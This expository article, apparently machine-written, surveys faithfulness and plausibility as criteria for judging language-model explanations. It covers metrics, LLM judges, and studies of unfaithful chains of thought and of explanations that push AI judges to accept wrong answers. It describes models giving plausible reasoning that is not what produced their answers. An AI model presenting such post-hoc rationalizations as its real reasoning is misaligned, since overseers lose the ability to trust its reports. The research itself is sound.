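# Faithfulness and plausibility as criteria for judging model explanations

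## What faithfulness and plausibility mean

A language model uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into an output text. People use such models to classify reviews, check factual claims and support decisions in medicine, law and finance, and they often want to know why a model gave the output it did. The weights do not help them much, since nobody can read a reason off so many numbers. Explainability researchers therefore look for something more readable to put beside the output. In this field, an explanation is any text, highlighting or structure that a system offers as the reason for a model's output.

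An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who also criticize researchers for repeatedly confusing the two.

### Three forms of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies the three forms of explanation that a reader will meet most often. All three can apply to an example sentence from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024): "The movie was boring but visually ok." Suppose a model labels this sentence negative.

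- A highlight explanation marks the input words that supposedly mattered most to the output. Here it marks "boring".
- A written explanation is a free-text reason that a model gives for its own output: "The review is negative because the writer was bored."
- A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer: "'Boring' is a serious complaint and 'visually ok' is faint praise, so the review is negative."

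A highlight over an input of *n* words is written as a row of *n* zeros and ones. For the film review it is 0001000, where the 1 marks "boring". Many methods instead give every word a score. Sun also covers highlights that mark pairs of words or pairs of phrases, because a fact-checking model may depend on a match between claim and evidence that no single word captures.

Written explanations and chains of thought look alike and differ mainly in when the model writes them. Let *x* be the input and *y* the answer. A system that predicts first and explains afterwards draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*) and then the explanation *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*). A system that uses a chain of thought *r* draws *r* from p(*r* | *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). (The distinction isn't sharp, because some systems write a free-text explanation first and infer the answer from it.) An explanation that comes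 after the answer cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause accurately. A chain of thought could have caused the answer, but the formula doesn't show how much it did. The probabilities for *y* may be nearly the same whatever *r* contains, in which case *r* is a post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning that supports an answer already settled by other means. Sun notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to improve performance, which may matter here because that aim differs from describing a computation.

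### The two definitions, and two loan models

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Here, "reasoning process" means whatever computation led from the input to the output, which need not resemble reasoning. It doesn't include everything the model has learned. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses. For example, a translation model may encode information about a sentence's grammatical structure without using it to translate. An explanation that cited the grammar would then be unfaithful, even though it described something real inside the model.

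An invented case illustrates the definitions. Model A refuses loans to applicants whose debts are high relative to their income, and nothing else affects its decision. Model B refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Both refuse the same applicant, who has large debts, a modest income and an address in one of those postcodes. She asks why, and might get any of three answers.

| Explanation | Convincing to most readers? | Faithful to model A? | Faithful to model B? |
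|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are high for your income" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Your postcode" | To few | No | Yes |
| "Your first name" | No | No | No |

She can't tell from the sentence about debts which model refused her, because it would be the same for either. If it was model B, she could pay off everything she owes, apply again and get the same refusal. Changing the postcode on the application would distinguish the models, because model B would then approve the loan and model A would still refuse it.

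So plausibility relates an explanation to a reader, and faithfulness relates it to a model. Replacing model A with model B makes the sentence about debts unfaithful but no less convincing. A different reader may change an explanation's plausibility without affecting its faithfulness. For example, Lyu and colleagues mention a graph that traces relevance through the layers of a network, which the model's developers may understand perfectly and other users not at all.

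A "convincing" explanation can be one that people believe as an account of how the decision was made, or one that they accept as a good reason for it. In a second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, which suggests the second sense. An applicant who has heard of lenders avoiding poor districts might believe that "your postcode" is why they were refused credit, but reject it as a reason for refusing anybody. The table uses the second sense, but a person who rates explanations could have either in mind.

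Lyu and colleagues give two extreme cases which show that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince no one. Asking people which features they would rely on for the same decision, then presenting their answer as the model's reason, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a real technique that is a less extreme version of the second case. An additional component learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each of the model's decisions. It learns what people tend to write, but nothing in that training guarantees that the text matches the model's computation.

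An implausible explanation can still be faithful. Suppose a highlight explanation for a film-review classifier marks "the" and "a" but not "awesome". The explanation may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really depend on "the" and "a" because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Lyu and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell which has happened. The applicant who is told "your first name" has the same problem, because the reason seems absurd but some third model might really use it.

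### Correctness is a third property

Neither criterion measures whether an explanation is true of the world. An explanation is correct if its statements are true and its steps valid, whatever the model did. The applicant's debts are high for her income, so "Your debts are high for your income" is a correct explanation for both models, even though model B did not use her debts. Suppose instead that her debts are low, but the bank mixed up two files and gave model A somebody else's high debts. The same explanation would then be false, but it would still be a faithful account of why model A refused her.

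A faithful explanation of a bad decision should therefore report the bad reasons behind it. People can detect model B's bad reasoning only if they can read "your postcode" in the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg require that a method explain a model's wrong predictions as well as it explains the right ones. A method that always produced sensible reasons would fail whenever the model's own reasons were not sensible.

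A plausible explanation can also be incorrect. Agarwal and colleagues observe that language models can write convincing reasoning that rests on false facts, because it convinces by imitating the structure of human argument. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct and whether or not it reflects the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that reasoning text often presents a valid path to the solution, but the model may have reached the solution another way. When it did, the text is correct and plausible but unfaithful. This combination is the most likely to go unnoticed, because checking the steps one by one turns up no error.

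An explanation can be faithful and still lead the reader to a false conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg look at systems with two parts: a selector that picks out some words of the input, and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as faithful by construction, since the predictor has no other input. But the selector can determine the answer itself and encode it in the pattern of the selection, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the system's decisions from the pattern alone, represented as rows of zeros and ones. On film reviews it scored 69.11 for one such system, where guessing scores 50; on news topics it scored 41.4, where guessing scores 25. They grant that this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, but it does show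 that nothing in the design prevents it. A reader who sees the word "disappointed" selected will assume that its meaning mattered, when the selection shows only that the predictor saw no other word. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness alone is not enough, and that what people naturally take an explanation to mean must also match how the model behaves.

### Where the words came from

As far as Jacovi and Goldberg know, the term "faithful interpretability" goes back to Harrington and colleagues in 1985. The work they cite is a volume on Harvey Friedman's research in the foundations of mathematics, where an interpretation translates one formal theory into another. Machine learning therefore seems to have borrowed the phrase but little of the definition, although later surveys cite the book for the definition too.

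The contrast between the two criteria is more recent. Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive from persuasive explanations in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman withdrew the paper two years later, unhappy with its writing and presentation, but by then the idea had spread. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) repeats Herman's warning that researchers who rely on human evaluation may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

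"Plausible" and "faithful" became a pair in a dispute over attention, the part of a network that assigns each input word a weight before the network combines them. The weights look like a highlight explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that they are not one, because one can often find very different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that it depends on what one wants from an explanation. Some earlier writers had asked only for a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much like the reasons people invent to justify what they have already done. By that standard, a second set of weights does no harm, since two reconstructions can both be plausible, and the way to assess them is to ask people. If the weights are supposed to be the one faithful account of how the model links input to prediction, the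 alternatives are a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce such alternatives and found them for some tasks, though they were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), another paper from the same month, reports a single experiment in which the two criteria gave opposite results. In about 700 comparisons on one collection of texts, people preferred trained attention weights in 34.7% of cases and untrained ones in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But using the trained weights to find the most influential word would have taken about 17 tries, which is worse than the random baseline.

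Terminology still varies. Plausibility is also called "persuasiveness" or "understandability", and faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "reliability" or "descriptive accuracy". "Fidelity" also has a narrower meaning when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree: the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the large model it explains. "Explainability" is especially ambiguous. Many authors assume that it implies faithfulness, but Wiegreffe and Pinter follow Rudin (2018) in using it for a plausible account that may not be faithful.

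### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

The attention dispute followed a pattern that Jacovi and Goldberg saw across the field. One researcher proposes an explanation method, and another finds a case where it misdescribes the model and concludes that it is not faithful. They consider this unproductive because every method will eventually fail such a test. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg then appeal to the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two). A large network can arrive at an output in far more ways than there are short explanations, so different processes must share an explanation, and it cannot match all of them exactly.

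This argument shows that something gets lost, which is not quite the same as being wrong. "Your debts are high for your income" leaves out where model A draws the line, but is accurate as far as it goes. An omission starts to mislead when the missing part contributed to the decision. For example, a model C might compute a risk score that depends four fifths on debts and one fifth on the postcode. The sentence about debts would then be partly faithful, because it names most of what produced the refusal but leaves out a part that the applicant would certainly want to know about. An all-or-nothing standard would put this sentence in the same class as "your first name".

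Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and suggest asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They see two ways to grade faithfulness. The first is by model and task, since a method might be reliable for film reviews and unreliable for question answering. The second is by region of the input, since a method that fails in general could still be trustworthy for a group of similar inputs, or even for a single decision. Two years earlier, *Explaining Explanations* made a related proposal to judge a method along the whole curve from the simplest description it can give to the most complete.

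The graded view has lasted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it explicitly and concludes that any check on an explanation must also have a graded outcome. But the field still has no agreed scale. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact formalization to others, and four years later Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, because papers tended to define it by whichever measurement they used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still finds the operational details under-specified, and proposes to settle them by прediction, so that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, "your debts are high for your income" would do well for model A, fairly well for model C, and badly for model B once an applicant with large debts applied from a different postcode.

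## How plausibility is measured

Plausibility depends on a reader, so measuring it has to involve readers. Researchers can show people an explanation and ask what they think of it, or collect explanations that people produced and check how closely the model's explanation resembles them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that most studies use one of these two methods. Some researchers now also use a language model in place of readers.

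### Rating scales

*On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (2022) uses a typical rating procedure for models that answer questions about pictures. Three online workers see the picture, the question, the model's answer and its explanation. Each rates whether the explanation justifies the answer, choosing "yes" (1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). An explanation's plausibility is the average of its three ratings, and the model's plausibility score is the average over 300 explanations.

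The average doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Votes of "yes", "weak yes" and "no" give (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56, the same score as two votes of "weak yes" and one of "weak no", although only the first set includes one rater who was fully convinced and another who was not convinced at all.

Many rating sheets have several questions. Sun lists fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness as common criteria for written explanations. For a chain of thought, raters also check whether each step is correct, whether the steps are in a logical order and whether they are enough to reach the answer. Some of these questions concern correctness more than plausibility, so a total score mixes the two.

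In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked raters to score explanations written by crowdworkers and by the language model GPT-3 on six qualities, and then to say whether each explanation was acceptable overall. Acceptability correlated 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer, 0.17 with factual accuracy and 0.05 with new information (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). These correlations are all weak, so no single quality explains the overall verdict, but acceptability was at least as closely related to grammar as to factual accuracy.

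### Choosing between two explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed workers a question, its correct answer and two explanations, one by GPT-3 and one by a person, and asked them to pick the better explanation or declare a tie. On common-sense questions, when the human explanations came from a collection called CoS-E, workers preferred GPT-3's in 44.8% of comparisons and the human one in 20.3%. When they came from ECQA, a more careful collection for the same kind of question, workers preferred GPT-3's in 34.4% and the human one in 52.7%. CoS-E contains many ungrammatical explanations, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A preference rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the explanations were compared with.

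The workers often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.2 and 0.5 in these comparisons.

The answer an explanation supports can also affect its rating. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. They avoided this problem by giving GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, but some of the explanations then supported answers that GPT-3 would not have given on its own.

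### Overlap with human highlights

The plausibility of highlight explanations can be measured without anyone looking at them. People mark the words that support the answer, and a program compares their marks with the words the explanation method highlighted. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides seven datasets with human highlights for this purpose, along with several measures of overlap.

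Let *H* be the set of words that people marked and *M* the set that the method marked. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

IOU = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H* ∪ *M*|

F1 combines precision, the share of the method's words that people also marked, with recall, the share of the people's words that the method found:

precision = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|, recall = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H*|

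F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people read the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" in a positive review and mark "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", while the method marks "gorgeous", "seductive" and "movie". Two words are in both sets and four are in at least one, so IOU is 2/4 = 0.5. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. For a single pair of highlights, each measure can be calculated from the other, since F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU).

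DeYoung and colleagues apply IOU to spans (unbroken stretches of text) and count a span as a match only if its IOU with a human span is above 0.5. If people marked "gorgeous, witty, seductive" as one span and the method marked "witty, seductive movie", the IOU is exactly 0.5, so the method gets no credit, just as if it had marked a span elsewhere in the review.

Many methods give every word a score instead of selecting some. To evaluate these methods, researchers gradually lower a threshold through the scores and record precision and recall at each point. The area under the resulting curve is called AUPRC. If a method ranks five words in the order "gorgeous", "seductive", "movie", "witty", "a", then precision is 1 at the first and second human-selected words and 3/4 at the third. The area, computed in steps, is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. This is much higher than 0.67 because the method gets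 some credit for ranking "witty" just below "movie".

People don't agree perfectly on highlights. When DeYoung and colleagues compared human annotators' highlights with a human reference, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. A method that scored 0.67 on the yes/no questions would agree with the reference about as well as a person does.

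The instructions given to annotators also affect plausibility scores. One of the seven datasets, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and annotators decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the "neither" cases, the instructions allowed them to mark words only in the second sentence, so a method loses points for marking a word in the first, however reasonable the choice. In several of the datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not all of it, so a method can also lose precision by finding good evidence that they left unmarked.

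### Similarity to a reference explanation

Measures for highlights are hard to apply to written explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* attributes this to the lack of a ground truth for free text. Many researchers nevertheless measure how similar the model's text is to a human-written explanation. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) explicitly uses this similarity to indicate how plausible users would find the text.

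The oldest of the common measures is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. For each length *n* up to some limit *N*, it takes the share *p*ₙ of the model's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines them:

BLEU-*N* = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

Here *b* is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Because the formula multiplies the shares, one zero makes the whole score zero.

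Scoring an explanation by its word overlap with a human reference can badly misjudge its plausibility, as an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues shows. The task was to explain why a man who is about to cook some meat "is cooking something to eat". GPT-3 wrote, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." The human reference begins "Meat is cooked in a kitchen, and is a food that you eat" and goes on to mention an oven mitt and hot utensils. Four of GPT-3's nine words match the reference, but no two consecutive words do, so BLEU-2 is zero without a correction for such cases. Two of the three workers nevertheless preferred GPT-3's explanation.

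BLEU-4 scores are often very low when there is only one reference explanation to compare against. *DesignQA* (2024), a test of how well models understand engineering documents, had one reference per explanation, and BLEU-4 was always near zero. It instead reports BLEU-2 and a measure that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. BERTScore makes a similar comparison word by word, and *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) argues for it over word-matching measures because it agrees better with human judgements. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) argues similarly for BLEURT, another measure that uses a language model.

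These measures tolerate different wording but can penalize a different reason. Someone might explain the cooking example by saying that meat is food, or that people who cook usually mean to eat. Both are good explanations, but a text that gives one may score poorly against a reference that gives the other.

### Expertise and variation among raters

Herrewijnen and colleagues identify two gaps in these practices. The first is that researchers rarely consider the rater's expertise. An explanation of a diagnosis that uses medical terms might convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice flawed reasoning or an invented finding. The score then depends on whom the researchers recruited, and an average over doctors and laypeople would describe neither group. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect and assess ratings according to the rater's background.

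The other gap is the use of a single reference explanation. People give different reasons for the same decision, especially on subjective questions. Two annotators may agree that a message is hate speech, one because of a particular word and the other because of what the message implies about a group, while a third may not consider it hateful. Scoring against a single reference treats one of these views as the standard and gives the others lower scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations and having experts in the field check the measure, but their opinion paper does not test how much either change would alter the scores.

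### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers give the rating sheet to a language model. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), the model is given the question, the possible answers, the answer being explained, the explanation and some human-written reference explanations. It scores the explanation −1, 0 or 1 on each of six criteria, for a total between −6 and 6, and the final score is the average of three runs. The original sheet had a seventh question about trust, which the researchers dropped as unrelated to plausibility. That decision is debatable if plausibility means being convincing. Including reference explanations may also bring back the problem of favouring one kind of reason.

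Model scores seem better able to replace human ones on some questions than on others. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The models' judgments agreed well with the people's on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. Agreement was weaker on whether it was brief enough, but the people also disagreed with each other about that.

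Results from law are weaker. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges' scores on European Court of Human Rights cases correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators' scores. The humans gave almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation for a judge to match. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models' highlights with one legal expert's in cases from the same court. Agreement was fair at best, and the estimate was unreliable because it came from only 30 documents.

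The choice of judge can matter too. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) had three models rate the trustworthiness of explanations. Two models' ratings correlated strongly (0.86), while the third's showed practically no correlation with either. No model's ratings correlated significantly with those of human participants. The highest correlation with human ratings was 0.498, with a p-value of 0.100, which implies only about a dozen data points, too few to rule out moderate agreement.

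### Explanations that change the verdict on an answer

In some studies, judges assess the answer rather than the explanation that comes with it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer was, from "impossible" to "very likely", with and without a model's arguments for or against it, and found that the arguments changed their ratings. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, made a similar comparison using 14 models that process images and text as the judges.

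Cai and colleagues showed each judge an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which the judge labelled definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the explanation, which could be a plain justification of the answer, the chain of thought that came with the answer, or a rewrite of that chain of thought using one of 41 persuasive techniques, such as compliments or threats. As controls, they used a vague text that could accompany any question and reasoning taken from a different question.

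| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, and the problem would have been hard to see from accuracy alone.

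Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers, *d*′, from its general reluctance to accept, *c*. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *C* the share of correct answers rejected, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*C*), *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*C*)]

Calculated from the averages in the table, *c* moves from −0.46 to −0.84 when a plain justification is added, while *d*′ moves only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also found a significant shift towards acceptance, with no clear change in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges were slightly more likely to reject answers accompanied by the vague text and much more likely to reject those with the borrowed reasoning. This suggests that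 the effect comes from specific support for the answer and not from the presence of text alone. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

The study also includes a human audit, in which four annotators rated 60 items without knowing which kind of explanation they were reading. They used a five-point scale for whether the text reads as reasoning for the answer. The chains of thought and persuasive texts averaged 4.54, and the controls averaged 1.92. The results table omits the plain justifications, so the audit does not confirm that people found them coherent. The annotators also did not say whether any explanation had convinced them, which is a stricter test than coherence.

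These results mean that when a model grades an answer and its explanation together, the grade for the answer will partly reflect how plausible the explanation is. They don't show that models overrate explanations, because the judges were grading the answers. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not with every model.

### What a high score means

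A high rating shows that the people who gave it found the explanation convincing, given the answer and instructions they saw. A high overlap or similarity score shows only that the explanation resembles what certain people produced. A high score from a model judge is evidence about people only after a separate comparison with their judgments. DeYoung and colleagues point out that, for highlights, neither agreement with human marks nor people's ratings can establish that the model relied on the marked words.

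## Why human ratings do not measure faithfulness

DeYoung and colleagues' warning about highlights applies to every form of explanation. Careful raters and large panels don't remove the problem, because faithfulness depends on how the model arrived at its output, and raters don't see that.

### The same text from different processes

A rater normally sees an input *x*, an output *y* and an explanation *e*, so the rating can be written as *R*(*x*, *y*, *e*). It also varies between raters, but it can't depend on anything that none of them sees. Faithfulness also depends on the process *m* by which the model turned *x* into *y*, so it can be written as *F*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *m*).

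The two loan models can have the same *x*, *y* and *e*, including the sentence about debts, but a different *m*. *R* is then the same for both models while *F* differs, so no rating of the sentence can accurately measure its faithfulness to both.

Adding raters doesn't help, because averaging their ratings reduces noise but the result is still a function of *x*, *y* and *e*. Using expert raters helps less than one might expect. A credit analyst can say more reliably than a layperson whether high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, but that is a judgement about lending, not about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't understand it can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. One exception is a researcher who built a model around a known rule, but she would judge explanations by comparing them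 with the rule, and whether she found them convincing would not matter.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason to doubt human judgements of chains of thought. Billions of parameters interact to produce an output, and nobody can yet trace how, so human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound even when they feel compelling. Learning to trace the computation would weaken this objection, but it would weaken the argument from identical text only if raters also saw the results.

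The argument shows that ratings don't determine faithfulness, but it leaves open whether they carry some information about it. Suppose 100 lenders send the same sentence about debts, but only 90 of them decide on debts and the other 10 use postcodes. Someone who believes all 100 sentences will be right 90 times, but only because most of these lenders decide on debts. Her ratings can't pick out the other ten, because she gives every sentence the same rating. Ratings would be more useful if unfaithful explanations tended to sound worse. The argument doesn't rule that out, and researchers can only find out by comparing ratings with some other measure of faithfulness.

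### Judgements, gold labels and user performance

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers who evaluate faithfulness not to ask people to judge the quality of explanations or to provide correct faithfulness labels, because people would be guessing in both cases. Training in the field doesn't seem to help much. In a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Jacovi and Goldberg cite, even experts trusted explanations too readily.

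A further rule excludes human gold labels, meaning the answers or highlights that people supply as a standard. Suppose people label the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and highlight "boring", but a model labels it positive because of the word "ok". An explanation that highlights "ok" would be faithful even though it has no overlap with the human highlight. If the explanation highlighted "boring" instead, it would match the human highlight perfectly but would not describe what the model did. Gold labels reflect people's beliefs about what a model should do, so they are least suitable for judging explanations of wrong predictions, which most need explaining.

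Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude user performance, which researchers measure by counting how often people get a task right with a model's help. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), for example, compared explanations by how much they helped people answer trivia questions. The reason for excluding this measure is less obvious, because nobody gives an opinion of the explanation. However, better performance does not show that the explanations were accurate about the model.

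Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that shows why user performance does not measure faithfulness. The system produces heat maps, which colour the input words according to their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. They give no numbers, but suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right. A user who accepts every answer makes 70 correct judgements. A user who accepts an answer only when the coloured words look sensible judges all 100 correctly, so the heat maps are perfect by the standard of user performance. She can learn from them when the model is right, but not how it works, because the system chose the words at random and a map could match the model's process only by accident.

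This can happen even when the link between appearance and accuracy is imperfect. If content words appear for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 18 wrong ones, making 74 correct judgements instead of the 70 they would get by accepting everything. Jacovi and Goldberg write that any degree of correlation will improve performance, which is a little too strong. If the rates were 60% and 40%, a user who followed the maps would make only 60 correct judgements. Still, a real system could behave like the invented one without anybody intending it, for instance if a method produced tidier highlights whenever the model was confident. User performance shows whether explanations are useful for a task, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not object to measuring it for that purpose.

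### People explaining their own behaviour

Psychologists met a similar problem in people's explanations of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something influenced people's behaviour and the experimenters then asked them what it was. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

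An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows (1977) is closer to the situation of someone rating an explanation. The experimenters varied details in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants read the file and reported which details had affected their impressions of her. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's impressions. The participants' reports closely resembled these guesses. Neither the reports nor the guesses matched the effects the experimenters measured, except for impressions of the applicant's intelligence.

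Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely by considering what could plausibly have caused it. On this account, their reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Similarly, a person who rates a model's explanation has general ideas about what influences decisions like the model's, but no access to what influenced this one.

Critics have questioned how much these experiments show about introspection. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that each participant typically saw only one version of the materials, so participants could not observe the differences that the experimenters found by comparing groups. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that people in the stockings experiment may have inspected the row from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. They would then favour the right-hand end, but could still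 fairly say that they had judged by quality. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they speak while doing the task. These criticisms concern whether people have access to their own reasons. They do little to defend the judgments of the observers, who had no access to the participants' reasons and mostly guessed wrong.

### Correlations between human responses and faithfulness scores

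Whether unfaithful explanations also sound worse is something researchers have begun to measure. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, studied four small models, now at least two years old, on multiple-choice questions. They trained the content of one reasoning step out of a model's weights and recorded how far the probability of its original answer *y* fell:

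faithfulness of a step = p(*y* | original model) − p(*y* | model after unlearning the step)

For a sample of 100 cases, people saw the question, the options, the chain of thought and the model's answer. They rated how well one highlighted step supported that answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings and the faithfulness scores was 0.15.

Some steps had negative scores because unlearning them made the original answer more likely. In one example, the step only stated background information. Tutek and colleagues found that negative scores often occur when the model has low confidence in its answer. When they excluded the steps with negative scores, the correlation rose to 0.27 (p < 0.02).

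A linear relation between the two measures accounts for 2% of the variation in either one before filtering and 7% after, based on the squared correlations. The sample is also small. If each of the 100 cases counts once, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, so the result is compatible with no relation or a moderate one. Tutek and colleagues conclude that people don't find the important steps plausible, which is a stronger claim than a weak correlation supports.

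Noise could be hiding a stronger relation. A standard formula in psychological testing relates the correlation that researchers observe to the one they would find with perfect measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the scores)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15. The unlearning scores are bound to be noisy, because a model may have another way to reach the same answer. Removing a step that the model used may then change very little, as Tutek and colleagues acknowledge.

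In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made a similar comparison for highlights. They scored each highlight by how well the marked words preserved the model's prediction compared with the same number of random words. They then compared these scores with the overlap (IOU) between the model's highlights and human ones. For each of three models on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 cases per model, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 but could not rule out smaller ones, as they acknowledge. The study also measured overlap with words that people had marked, not people's ratings of the model's highlights.

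Intuition about highlights is sometimes right. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, one method marks "gorgeous" and "seductive" in the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and another marks "a" and "movie". Most people would guess that the first highlight is more faithful. In four examples where a method picked out "a" instead of an adjective like "gorgeous", its highlight did not beat even one random set of words, so the guess would have been right. But on e-SNLI, a highlight's resemblance to human highlights gave no detectable guidance about its faithfulness.

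Low correlations like these are only modest evidence against human ratings, because faithfulness tests don't agree well with each other either. Wang and colleagues delete internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, then measure how much less probable its answer becomes. On one model and one dataset, their scores correlated at 0.25 with the unlearning scores and only about 0.10 with tests that alter the text of the reasoning. Human ratings therefore match the unlearning scores about as well as this other faithfulness test does, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different kinds of correlation. The case against ratings has to rest mainly on what raters can see.

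### Expert labels and the meaning of agreement

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, are more hopeful about what readers can do. They collected chains of thought from four models released in 2024 and 2025, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful after reading the question, the reasoning and the answer. The experts first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still couldn't settle. This produced 1,183 labelled chains, 389 of them (33%) unfaithful.

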